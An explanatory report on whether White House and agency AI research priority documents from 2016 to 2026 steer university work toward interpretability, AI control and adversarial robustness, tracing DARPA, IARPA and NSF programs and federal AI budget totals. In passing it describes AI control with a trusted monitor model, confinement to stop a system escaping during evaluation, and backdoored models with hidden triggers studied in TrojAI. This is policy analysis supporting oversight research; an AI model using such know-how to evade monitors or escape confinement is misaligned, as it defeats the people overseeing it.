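# Do US federal research priority documents redirect academic work toward AI control?

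## What are federal research priority documents, and what can they order?

A federal research priority document is a White House or interagency text that tells US government agencies which research to favor. It appropriates no money itself, but the agencies have money to spend. Two of them matter a great deal for AI research at universities: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science across most fields, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky technical work for the military. Since 2016, a series of these documents has dealt with artificial intelligence. Recent ones name three areas of research: interpretability (making AI systems understandable), AI control (keeping them within bounds) and adversarial robustness (making them hard to subvert). Whether this changes what professors and their students work on depends first on what the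 documents can legally require, which is very little.

### Who holds which lever

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House's science office. Congress set it up in 1976 to advise the president, and its role is still mostly advisory. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a report for Congress, put the office's entire appropriation for that year at $7.96 million. OSTP also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body through which agencies coordinate their research.

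The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more power, because agencies must send it their budget proposals before the president asks Congress for money. Congress then decides how much to appropriate and can disregard the president's request. Within the limits Congress sets, the agencies write the calls for proposals, choose the reviewers and sign the awards.

### The documents, 2016 to 2026

The first of the AI plans was the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). A task force of officials from NSF, DARPA and other agencies wrote it for the whole executive branch. The fourth of its seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The plan states that it "does not define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies", which could pursue priorities that fit their own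 missions and budgets.

MITRE (2018), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, told the White House that this wording had weakened the plan. It wanted the plan to name a lead agency for every goal and to state that OSTP and OMB intended to check budget requests against it. According to MITRE, the council had the most effect over the previous 25 years when OSTP and OMB staff reinforced a research plan during budget season. MITRE gave no figures for this, but the claim is consistent with who controls the money.

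*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), from the National Science and Technology Council, kept the disclaimer even though an executive order from February 2019 had told agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgets. In the cover letter, Michael Kratsios, then a deputy assistant to the president, wrote that the update set no agency agendas but did provide "an expectation for the overall portfolio". The executive order covered AI research in general and didn't single out safety.

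Since January 2021, the plans have also been required by statute. Section 9413 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires an interagency committee to write an AI research plan, update it at least every three years, propose a coordinated budget to OMB and report spending to Congress. It does not require NSF or anyone else to fund what the plan names. The next update was the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2023), which reaffirmed the eight strategies of 2019 and added a ninth. The update after that was due by May 2026.

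OSTP also led the writing of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, the plan advises NSF, DARPA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prioritize interpretability, AI control and robustness. This advice is not binding. The binding documents released the same day as the plan were three executive orders, on the AI models the government buys, AI exports and permits for data centers, and none of them concerns this research.

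The document most closely tied to funding is the annual memorandum on research budget priorities, because the director of OMB signs it together with the director of OSTP. It goes to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. The September 2025 memo, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), lists "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among its areas of emphasis, along with adversarial robustness.

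Ten months later, the same two officials issued the latest memo, for fiscal year 2028, known as NSTM-5 (National Science and Technology Memorandum 5). *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) lists fourteen pages of priorities but omits AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Its main AI priority is the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, which Kratsios and Vought contrast with "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". They don't explain the omission. They may have judged that companies now pay for interpretability themselves, or the memo may simply have had a different theme.

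Even where NSTM-5 names a topic, it only gives agencies priorities "to consider, as appropriate". Its one hard deadline gave every agency with $3 billion or more in research budget authority 90 days to submit an action plan. But those plans cover only how agencies fund science, such as longer grants and quicker review. Kratsios and Vought excluded budget priorities from the plans.

Four weeks after NSTM-5, the White House published its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which includes the words missing from NSTM-5. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires OSTP's director to submit a science strategy after each new National Security Strategy, and this document meets that requirement. It is the first White House document with this title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). An appendix updates the government's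 list of critical and emerging technologies. It lists twelve subfields under AI and autonomy, including "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security". Agencies "should" give the listed technologies a dedicated focus, but the subfields only illustrate what each heading covers. The strategy leaves research budget priorities to NSTM-5.

An NSF budget officer who wants a reason to favor interpretability can find one in the Action Plan and another in a national security strategy, but none in the memo that guides the next budget request. The omission doesn't bar NSF from funding interpretability, but it leaves the support in the documents least directly tied to funding.

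### What the three terms cover

Interpretability is research on making an AI system's behavior and internal workings understandable to people, for example by tracing which parts of a network become active when a model gives a false answer. Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to work as intended while someone tries to make it fail, such as by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera misreads it, or by wording a request to get around a chatbot's restrictions. AI control is research on keeping AI systems within authorized bounds and showing that they stay there.

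The term "control" can cause confusion because AI safety researchers often use it in a narrower sense, for safeguards that should hold even if the model is working to get around them. A typical example is a weaker but trusted model that checks what the stronger one does.

Federal documents use "control" much more broadly than AI safety researchers do. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wanted AI systems to operate in "a controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner", a standard that would apply to any well-engineered system. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee describes AI control as making sure that AI systems "remain in human control". The August 2026 list includes "Autonomous command and control", a military operations topic, two lines above "Interpretability and control". When Kratsios and Vought ask for research on "the mathematics of optimization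 and control", they mean the theory behind autopilots and thermostats. A search for "control" in federal award records would therefore return a lot of work that no AI safety researcher would recognize as AI control, so a count based on the word alone would be a poor measure of research in the field.

### From a document to a paper

For a priority document to change what appears in journals and at conferences, roughly the following steps must occur, and any of them can fail.

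1. An agency puts the topic in its budget request. Blevins describes the annual memo as an aid for this, and OSTP doesn't review the agencies' proposals before they go to OMB. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final choices. An agency under mild pressure can attach the favored phrase to a program it already runs.
2. Congress appropriates the money. It may grant less than the request, or pay for something else. It may also grant one large sum for research without mentioning any topic, and then the priority is worth whatever the agency decides it is worth.
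3. The agency issues a solicitation, which is a public call for research proposals on stated topics. The strong version comes with set-aside money, meaning funds reserved for proposals that answer that particular call. In the weak version the topic joins a list of twenty in a general call and competes with the other nineteen.
4. Researchers apply. The principal investigator, who leads a funded project and answers for it, has to want the money enough to propose something. Moving a working laboratory to a new topic costs time, output and reputation (the switching cost), so the applicants may be the people who were there already. MITRE doubted Washington's pull on this point back in 2018. It put federal AI research at just over $1.5 billion, against about $6 billion of US venture capital for AI in 2017, and called the government "neither the intellectual leader nor predominant sponsor" of the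 field.
5. The agency makes awards. Kratsios and Vought themselves complain that consensus-driven peer review "excels at advancing established lines of inquiry" and handles unusual ideas less well. That is a handicap for a newcomer with an odd proposal about AI control.
6. The grant trains people. Students and postdoctoral researchers learn a subject by working on it. A three-year grant can end before a doctorate does, which is one argument for the awards of five years or more that Kratsios and Vought want to see. Graduates may also take what they learned to a company.
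7. The group publishes. The work may fail, or it may come out after the models it studied are obsolete. It may also be a paper that the group would have written without the grant.

Losses compound across the seven steps. If each step preserved four fifths of the original intention (an invented figure, for scale), about a fifth would remain in the published work.

The route is also slow. According to the hearing charter *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee scheduled a July 22, 2026 hearing on the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027. That was one day after the White House issued its priorities for fiscal year 2028. Money for 2028 can't be spent before October 2027. Agencies must then solicit and review proposals, and the research takes another year or two, so the first papers resulting from that budget will probably appear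 around 2029 or 2030. The memo that did name interpretability covered a fiscal year that began only in October 2026, so finding few papers traceable to it yet would be almost no evidence about its effect.

An agency with a broad appropriation can often skip the first two steps by steering money it already has toward a new topic. Kratsios and Vought rely on this discretion when they ask how agencies can use their 2026 and 2027 budgets to try new ways of funding. The language of the priorities spreads even faster. Boston University's notice *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) went out within days of that year's memo and presented it as "a forecast" of the next budget request. A professor who reads such a notice can rewrite a proposal the same week. Favored phrases can therefore appear in grant abstracts before any new money arrives, so an early increase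 in those phrases is weak evidence that the research has changed.

### What would count as redirection

Suppose a laboratory already has a student and a foundation grant for a study of how language models store facts. NSF then announces money for interpretability, and the laboratory wins $500,000 for the same study. The award database now lists one more interpretability project, but the study would have happened anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for the share of funded work that nobody would have done without the program, and for this grant it is zero.

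If the laboratory can now spend the foundation's money on a second interpretability student, the federal funding still adds some interpretability work. If the foundation's money goes to a robotics project, the federal interpretability money has in practice paid for robotics.

Kratsios and Vought apply a version of this test in NSTM-5. They say agencies that want to greatly expand later-stage development should explain "why such activities would not occur absent Federal support". They don't ask for this explanation for foundational research, which would include most university work on interpretability.

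Redirection also comes in degrees. The weakest is relabeling, which means describing existing work in a funder's preferred words without changing the work. For example, an engineer who studies fault detection might start calling it AI control.

A program has a larger effect if it produces new projects, in which laboratories take up questions they would otherwise have left alone. The effect is larger still if it brings in new people, such as a student who writes a thesis on interpretability instead of computer vision, or a professor who takes on the work of switching from another field. The effect is largest if the program produces new results that the field would not have had without it, or would have had only years later.

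One degree of redirection doesn't guarantee the next. For example, an established interpretability group can spend a federal grant on a new project without bringing anyone new into the field, and a newcomer can spend three years learning the subject without finding anything notable.

The evidence gets harder to collect in the same order. Grant abstracts are public, so anyone can count the words in them. Checking whether researchers changed topics requires following their publications for years before and after the funding arrived. Checking whether the funding produced new results requires estimating what would have happened without it. One way is to compare applicants who won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to build data systems that track both groups.

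## Which programs followed the plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023?

The White House documents of 2025 and 2026 are too new to have produced many papers, but federal officials have credited a number of research programs to the older plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023. These programs are a good place to look for evidence that priority documents change what universities study. However, the best known of them, DARPA's Explainable AI program, was under way before the 2016 plan came out, and the others had plausible causes besides a plan.

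### What the plans asked for

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council called explainability a key research challenge. It wanted AI systems "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results to users", and gave the example of a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. It also discussed robustness, describing attackers who contaminate a system's training data or wear prosthetics that fool face recognition.

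The 2016 plan came closest to what AI safety researchers now call AI control in a short passage on long-term safety. The council wanted research on systems that check their own behavior against their designers' original goals, and on "confinement strategies" to keep a system from escaping during evaluation.

The 2019 plan reprinted the 2016 text with minor edits and added updates in shaded boxes. In the box on safety, the National Science and Technology Council conceded that technical solutions to known attacks "remain elusive". It asked for algorithms with "provable robustness guarantees against classes of adversaries" and for methods of containing AI that would still work as systems became more capable.

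By 2023 the focus had shifted to large pretrained models such as GPT-4. The Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) called for techniques for "explaining and interpreting model outputs" and for these models to better withstand adversarial attack.

### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. The program's purpose was military. For example, an intelligence analyst whose software flags a video, or an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle, needs to know when to trust the system's output.

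In his briefing *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* on August 11, 2016, program manager David Gunning told potential bidders to expect about eight to twelve development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, plus one team to study the psychology of explanation. DARPA ended up with eleven development teams and the psychology team, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). At Gunning's rates, the eleven teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over the four years. This estimate is calculated from planning figures and excludes the psychology team and the government's own evaluators.

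DARPA steered this work much more tightly than it would have through a general call for proposals. Its solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), ruled out grants and offered only contracts, cooperative agreements and similar instruments. Each team had 18 months to build a system and demonstrate it on a problem of its own choosing. A further 30 months went to evaluations, which were originally designed to use common test problems. Universities did much of the work. The University of California, Berkeley ran one team with Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the company Kitware. The company Charles River Analytics ran another with the University of Massachusetts and Brown.

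Only part of this was interpretability in today's sense. Gunning and Aha wrote that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" because it cared about explanations that help a human user. It pursued three technical strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can make sense of, or trains it to generate explanations.
- Interpretable models replace the network with something more structured, such as a list of rules or a model of causes.
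- Model induction treats the system as a black box, feeds it inputs and infers an approximate explanation from the outputs.

Model induction does not involve examining a system's internals. The Charles River team, by contrast, searched a network's internal representations for concepts a user would recognize, then added or removed those concepts to see how the network's behavior changed. This kind of experiment would be familiar to an interpretability researcher in 2026.

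### Programs on attacks and robustness

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program on February 6, 2019. Two months earlier, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, had announced Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) and Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI). The National Science and Technology Council listed all three programs in its 2019 plan as efforts to combat attacks on AI systems.

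GARD develops defenses for machine learning models and ways to find out how far each defense applies. By July 2024 it had also produced a virtual testbed, a software toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials, all in a public repository, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024). Researchers who never held a DARPA contract can use these tools, and a count of awards would miss that use.

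TrojAI is about models that behave normally until a trigger appears in their input, because an attacker has contaminated their training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public challenge for IARPA in which teams try to detect such models. This is closer to AI control than most of the federal work in these years, because ordinary testing overlooks this kind of hidden behavior. Still, the adversary in TrojAI is a person who tampered with the model, while AI control researchers worry about the model itself.

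### The National Science Foundation's programs

In 2019, NSF and Amazon issued a joint call for research on fairness in AI. The topics also included transparency, explainability and accountability, so a group that worked on explaining a model's decisions could apply without changing fields, as long as it connected the work to fairness.

NSF's AI Research Institutes are much larger projects, and many of them focus on a particular use. One develops AI that helps older adults and their caregivers, and another helps fruit growers deal with frost and drought. At least two have "trustworthy" in their names. The AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography was running by the summer of 2022, when it took part in a workshop on what makes AI trustworthy to environmental scientists. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which NIST co-sponsors,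 followed in May 2023. "Trustworthy" is a broad term, and earning forecasters' trust in a storm model is very different from keeping an AI agent within authorized bounds.

The NSF program closest to AI control is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which opened in February 2023 in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It supports foundational research on AI systems that learn and that researchers can show, with high confidence, to be safe. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the program requires anyone who claims that a system meets a safety specification to provide rigorous evidence from experiments, mathematical proof or both. This requirement comes close to the half of the definition of AI control that concerns showing that a system stays within bounds.

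Amazon and the philanthropies helped fund two of these NSF programs, the one on fairness and the one on safe learning. They may have joined programs that NSF was going to run anyway, or they may have been the reason NSF ran them. Outside funding, as well as the plans, could therefore explain why these two programs exist.

### Which came first

A plan can't have caused a program that predates it, so the dates rule out some claims of causation but can't establish the rest.

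| Program | Public start | Plans already out | Where officials credited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | Briefing in August 2016; work from May 2017 | None at the briefing | 2019 plan |
| SAILS and TrojAI (IARPA) | December 2018 | 2016 | 2019 plan |
| GARD (DARPA) | February 2019 | 2016 | 2019 plan; 2024 progress report |
| Fairness in AI (NSF and Amazon) | By June 2019 | 2016 | 2019 plan |
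| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | February 2023 | 2016, 2019 | 2024 progress report |
| TRAILS (NSF and NIST) | May 2023 | 2016, 2019 | 2024 progress report |

Explainable AI is the clearest case of a program conceived before the plan it appeared to follow. DARPA formulated it in 2015, and a White House subcommittee ordered the first plan on June 15, 2016. Gunning briefed bidders that August, and a professor who decided to bid soon afterward could not have been responding to the plan, which came out in October. In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council nevertheless listed Explainable AI among the programs that agencies had initiated since the 2016 plan, which is true only if the program began with its kickoff in May 2017.

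Agencies' existing programs may well have shaped the plans, rather than the reverse. Lynne Parker, an NSF division director, and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, co-chaired the interagency task force for the 2016 plan, and its members included John Launchbury of DARPA. The task force used an Office of Management and Budget survey of every agency that funded computing research, so the plan drew on existing programs that it was meant to guide.

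The wording also fits a plan that recorded what agencies already intended to do. Gunning's slides had a chart with decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end and deep learning at the accurate but opaque end. Two months later the National Science and Technology Council wrote that decision trees come with built-in explanations "but are generally less accurate", and drew the same conclusion about what researchers should build. Many people in machine learning held this view in 2016, so the resemblance doesn't prove copying.

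The programs of 2018 and 2019 are harder to judge. They all came too early for the 2019 plan to have caused them, and GARD came five days before the February 2019 executive order that directed agencies to prioritize AI. But the 2016 plan had been out for more than two years by then, long enough for an agency to prepare a program. Its passage on contaminated training data describes roughly what TrojAI later studied.

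During those two years, though, researchers also learned a lot about how to make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", according to the council's own 2019 update. A DARPA or IARPA program manager who follows the literature would have seen this research. In September 2018, DARPA also announced AI Next, a multiyear campaign whose main areas included the robustness and security of AI. Matheny ran IARPA while co-chairing the task force. An official who already thinks AI security deserves a program can write the topic into a national plan and also start preparing the program, in which case both result from that belief.

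The 2023 plan cannot have prompted the NSF programs of that year. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems opened about three months before the plan. TRAILS was announced in the same month as the plan, but NSF has to solicit, review and select proposals before it can announce an institute, so that competition must have begun well before. The earlier plans remain possible causes. However, the council had called for research on AI safety more than six years before NSF opened a program with "safe" in its name. That is a long time for a priority to take effect, and the arrival of two co-funders explains the timing better.

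The text of the solicitations cannot settle whether these programs responded to the plans. The original call for Explainable AI came before all three plans, so it could not have cited them, and the announcement of GARD could have cited only the 2016 plan. Even where a citation was possible, it would be weak evidence, because an official can add a sentence about national priorities to a finished draft in a few minutes, as a professor can to a proposal.

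### Two progress reports, one method

The government has twice reported on progress under the plans. NITRD, the program that coordinates computing research across federal agencies, produced the *2016–2019 Progress Report*, which the White House released on November 20, 2019. It sorted three years of work under the eight strategies of the June 2019 plan. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, counted 23 agencies in the report and quoted its description of their activities as "responsive to and well-aligned with" the plan. The activities may have been well aligned, but almost none can have been responsive to the plan, which was only five months old when the report came out.

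The second report, published in July 2024, covers 2020 to 2024. It groups the work under the nine strategies of the May 2023 plan and emphasizes what came after that plan. The National Science and Technology Council concluded that the work amounted to "a comprehensive response to the 2023 Strategic Plan update", but more than three years of the period covered came before the update. The two reports' official statements of purpose are nearly identical apart from the plan named at the end, as NITRD's catalog entry for the first report shows.

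The plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 have broad headings, such as long-term research investment, and almost any later federal AI research program would fit under one of them. A program's fit with an earlier plan therefore doesn't show that the plan led to it.

The headings in the federal plans are at least as broad. The council's 2019 list of research programs on AI safety and security includes the Transportation Department's guidance on automated vehicles, which is not a research program, and a Defense Department commitment to "leading in military ethics and AI safety", which the council had already listed under ethics. In the 2024 report, the section on human-AI collaboration includes a virtual assistant on the Patent Office's website that answers trademark questions. The safety section includes a DARPA program that detects manipulated video and NSF's large cybersecurity program, which the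 council described as "not an AI-specific program".

Programs can also move between headings. The council's passage on explainability is under the safety strategy, but in 2019 the council listed the Explainable AI program under the ethics strategy. GARD was listed under safety and security in 2019, as evidence that agencies had acted on the 2016 plan, and under shared datasets in 2024, as evidence that they had acted on the 2023 plan.

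The 2024 report has a grid showing which of 21 federal bodies put "some level of effort" into each of nine strategies. Eleven have a mark for safety and security, but a small project gets the same mark as a billion-dollar program. The entry for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program gives its purpose and partners but not its budget or number of awards.

People close to the programs also helped write the reports. When the first report came out, Henry Kautz, who headed NSF's Information and Intelligent Systems division, told colleagues that the division had been "deeply involved in creating this report". His email appears in UCD4IDS's *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), a notice from a data science group at the University of California, Davis. Lynne Parker headed the same division when she co-chaired the task force for the 2016 plan. Michael Littman headed it in 2024,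 when he and Neil Gerr of DARPA were on the writing team for the second report. These officials were describing their own agencies' work in terms those agencies had helped choose. This was not improper, because they knew the programs best.

The main defect of both reports is that they start with what agencies did and then look for a plan heading to put it under. A fairer test would start with what a plan requested, look for a matching program, and count the requests that nobody took up. The 2016 passage on long-term safety is a good test case because it is specific. It requested confinement strategies and self-monitoring systems, and the council reprinted that request in 2019. None of the safety programs listed on the facing pages meets it, and the three research programs among them all deal with outside attackers. The closest match in the 2024 report is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which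 needed philanthropic partners to be set up in the form it took. The plan therefore seems to have had little effect for years on the subject nearest to AI control.

### What a plan can do for a program it didn't start

The order of events only helps show whether a plan led to a program's creation. A plan might still expand an existing program, keep it running or connect it with others, and any of these could lead to research that would not otherwise have happened.

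The best evidence that the plans had an effect is in coordination between agencies. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council noted that no working group coordinated AI research across agencies, and it recommended a framework for doing so. Three years later it had a committee of agency heads, a subcommittee of agency AI leaders and a working group of program managers, and it described this structure as a way to carry out the recommendation. But the subcommittee was older than the plan. HPC User Forum slides give its charter date as May 6, 2016, and one of its assigned functions was to publish a strategic plan. So the plan was partly a product of the coordination that people credit it with. The working group, however, was formed after the plan, and its program managers write solicitations.

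Some joint work followed the plans. NIST and NSF share the cost of TRAILS. DARPA's Explainable AI researchers collaborated with IARPA to apply their methods to TrojAI's problem of finding poisoned models. A working group where program managers meet regularly would make such projects easier to arrange. But federal agencies have run joint programs for decades without an AI plan, and nobody has shown that these projects began in a meeting of the working group.

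A plan may also protect a program from its own agency or from a new administration. A new president took office between Explainable AI's solicitation and its kickoff. Its program manager, Gunning, could have pointed to a White House document that called explainability a key challenge. He probably didn't need to, since his pitch rested on the Defense Department's need for autonomous systems that its own people could trust, an argument that works under any president. Protection would matter more at NSF, where AI safety competes with every other branch of computer science and has no military demand behind it.

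The third possibility is the budget. MITRE claims that research plans work best when White House staff reinforce them during budget season. This is plausible here because agencies now report AI research as a separate budget category, with NITRD figures going back to fiscal year 2018. A budget examiner can use these figures to ask an agency why its AI spending is so low. But the category covers all AI research, so an agency can satisfy the examiner by spending more on robotics and crop forecasting without spending more on interpretability.

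The case that the plans influenced research is reasonable for AI in general but weaker for the narrow subjects of interpretability and control. The agencies' internal budget drafts from before and after each plan could settle the question. If explainability or safety rose in priority in those drafts, and officials gave the plan as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence than anything in the two progress reports.

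### What Explainable AI achieved

DARPA's Explainable AI program aimed to make AI systems more explainable without much loss of accuracy, and to help people understand and appropriately trust them. Whoever deserves credit for it, the work shows what a program can deliver when an agency backs a priority with contracts, deadlines and four years of funding.

DARPA tested explainable AI systems on people, in evaluations overseen by the Naval Research Laboratory. The evaluations compared a system that explained every decision with the same system giving partial or no explanations, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. The measures included users' satisfaction, how well they could predict the system, how well they did their task and whether they trusted the system when they should. Including that last measure made the design a serious one, because a convincing explanation can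 easily make people trust a wrong answer.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's DARPA briefing from the program's last year, reports that the program's studies had involved about 12,700 participants by 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. Explanations were most valuable when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of reading an explanation could also make people do worse.

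These findings are useful but fall well short of a general method for making AI systems understandable. In addition, about 85 percent of the participants did the experiments unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. DARPA had built the program for intelligence analysts and military operators, who have more training and much more at stake.

The individual projects had mixed results too. In one, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar cases from its training. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had learned something about the algorithm, which was the goal, but this is not evidence that patients would get better diagnoses.

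Another technique checked whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The gains are small, but they suggest that explainability doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

The result that matters most for AI control came from the work with IARPA. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built an interactive tool for examining models that might have been poisoned. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. The team also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger to set off the hidden behavior, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

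DARPA also delivered software. On its program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, it had promised a library of modules for building future explainable systems, and the XAITK site exists to distribute such tools. There is less evidence that the program met its central promise. Gunning's 2016 chart of accuracy against explainability was labeled "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the positions on it. Turek used the chart again in 2021, with the program's own techniques added, and it was still labeled "notional".

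## How much federal money has gone to interpretability, control and robustness?

No federal budget table gives an amount for interpretability, AI control or adversarial robustness. The government does publish a total for all AI research, which rose from just under $1 billion requested for fiscal year 2020 to an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025. The few budget lines that agencies describe in words suggest that the three subjects made up between $36 million and $244 million of the plans for fiscal year 2025, or roughly 1 to 7 percent of that year's AI research request. This estimate depends on some crude assumptions.

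### The totals for all AI research

NITRD collects the totals from the agencies, and the National Science and Technology Council publishes them in a yearly supplement to the president's budget. The first total, for fiscal year 2020, was a request for $973.5 million, though AIhub's *USA releases American AI initiative annual report* (2020) presented it as spending. The total left out the military, as Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019) pointed out. Michael Kratsios said at the time that defense programs added nearly $1 billion.

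The table gives the totals in millions of dollars. They include defense unless marked otherwise.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted or estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5 (nondefense) | about 1,118 (nondefense) | |
| 2021 | 1,502.5 (nondefense) | | 2,409.6 (nondefense: 1,753.7) |
| 2022 | about 1,700 (nondefense) | 2,550.3 (nondefense: 1,728.2) | 2,914.1 |
| 2023 | 2,647.3 (nondefense: 1,844.2) | 2,949.2 | 3,121.9 |
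| 2024 | 3,085.8 | 2,977.5 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025 | 3,316.1 | 4,191.3 | |
| 2026 | 2,822.8 | | |

The 2021 request comes from NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, and the 2020 enacted figure is calculated from the growth rate given there. The figures with a nondefense version beside them, from 2021 to 2023, are from the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022). NITRD lists the next three, up to the 2024 request. The council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) gives the 2023 actual, the 2024 enacted figure and the 2025 request. The figures from the 2024 actual onward are from the council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) and include supplemental appropriations for 2024 and 2025. The older figures don't, but the difference is less than $90 million in any year.

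Requests rose from $973.5 million to $3.1 billion over four years, partly because defense was added to the count partway through. The 2023 request was reported both with and without defense, which accounts for about $800 million of it.

Even after the military began reporting its AI research, its numbers were incomplete. The Army reported zero for 2021 and $75.3 million for 2022. It surely had some AI research in 2021, which probably went unreported. The Army's $75.3 million makes up more than half of the government-wide increase between those two years. Nondefense AI research fell slightly over the same period.

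### How agencies decide what counts as AI

NITRD splits AI research into two parts. Core AI is research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine learning or computer vision. The "crosscut" is the AI portion of work that agencies file under another heading, such as robotics, cybersecurity or data management. Each agency has to decide how large that portion is.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, seems to use a fixed percentage to estimate the AI portion of its data management research. Each supplement covers three years, and the AI portion works out to the same share in all three: 17.8 percent in the 2022 supplement, 30.5 percent in the 2024 supplement and 40.3 percent in the 2026 supplement. A count of individual projects would be unlikely to give the same share three years in a row, particularly when one of those years is a request for money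 not yet spent.

The last two supplements both cover fiscal year 2024, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the percentage of research counted as AI. Between the two reports, NIH's figure for data management research that year rose by $18 million, while the AI portion rose by $136 million. Medical data research may have come to use much more AI than NIH first assumed, but the AI total could rise this way without any researcher starting a new project.

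Across all agencies, the 2024 figure rose by about $900 million between the two supplements. NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy account for almost $650 million of that. At NSF, total computing research rose by more than its AI part, so its AI growth may well be real. At NIH and the Department of Energy, the AI part rose by more than the total. Those two agencies either moved money from other computing research to AI or started counting existing work as AI. The NIH percentages suggest that NIH, at least, did the latter.

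The National Science and Technology Council instead says that actual figures exceed requests because agencies receive and fund more good proposals in high-priority areas than they planned for. This could explain part of the gap, but it can't explain a percentage that changes for all years at once.

There was also a political reason to count generously. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020), the administration committed to doubling nondefense research funding for AI and quantum information science by fiscal year 2022, and a broad definition of AI makes that commitment easier to meet. There is no direct evidence that agencies stretched the definition for this purpose, and counting the spending is hard enough to produce odd numbers without bad faith. Kratsios called the work "extraordinarily complicated and taxing on the agencies",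 according to Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*.

The totals also omit some of the research most relevant to this question. IARPA has no row in the budget tables, so its two programs on attacks against AI systems are probably absent, apart from whatever NIST reports for its part in TrojAI. DARPA filed part of GARD, its program on defending AI models, under data management, and counted none of its data management money as AI. NITRD covers only unclassified work, as the National Science and Technology Council noted in its 2024 progress report.

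### What share goes to the three subjects

NITRD's definition of AI research includes the "examination of trustworthiness", as quoted in GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022). The totals therefore include safety research, but no supplement breaks them down by topic. The newest supplement includes a focus area called "Security and resilience of AI systems", whose description uses the same phrase about interpretability, controllability and steerability as the September 2025 budget memo. The National Science and Technology Council gives no dollar figure for it.

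The best substitute is a list in which agencies explain budget changes of more than $10 million. The National Science and Technology Council published one with the fiscal year 2025 request, and several of its entries mention relevant work:

- DARPA expected to spend $32.8 million less on AI and $21.0 million less on data management, mostly because a group of programs was ending. Two of the five programs named under AI are relevant: GARD and Assured Autonomy. GARD is also one of the four named under data management.
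- The Department of Homeland Security wanted $16 million more for a mixture of AI security, software assurance, data security and privacy.
- The Department of Energy wanted $28.8 million more for trustworthy AI, privacy technology, AI for computational science and graduate fellowships.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, wanted $30 million for computers on which to test AI models for dangerous uses.
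- NIST wanted $43.5 million for an AI initiative that the entry doesn't describe.

The national AI institutes, listed separately, add $72.3 million. Two years earlier the council had sorted the institutes into eleven themes, one of them trustworthy AI.

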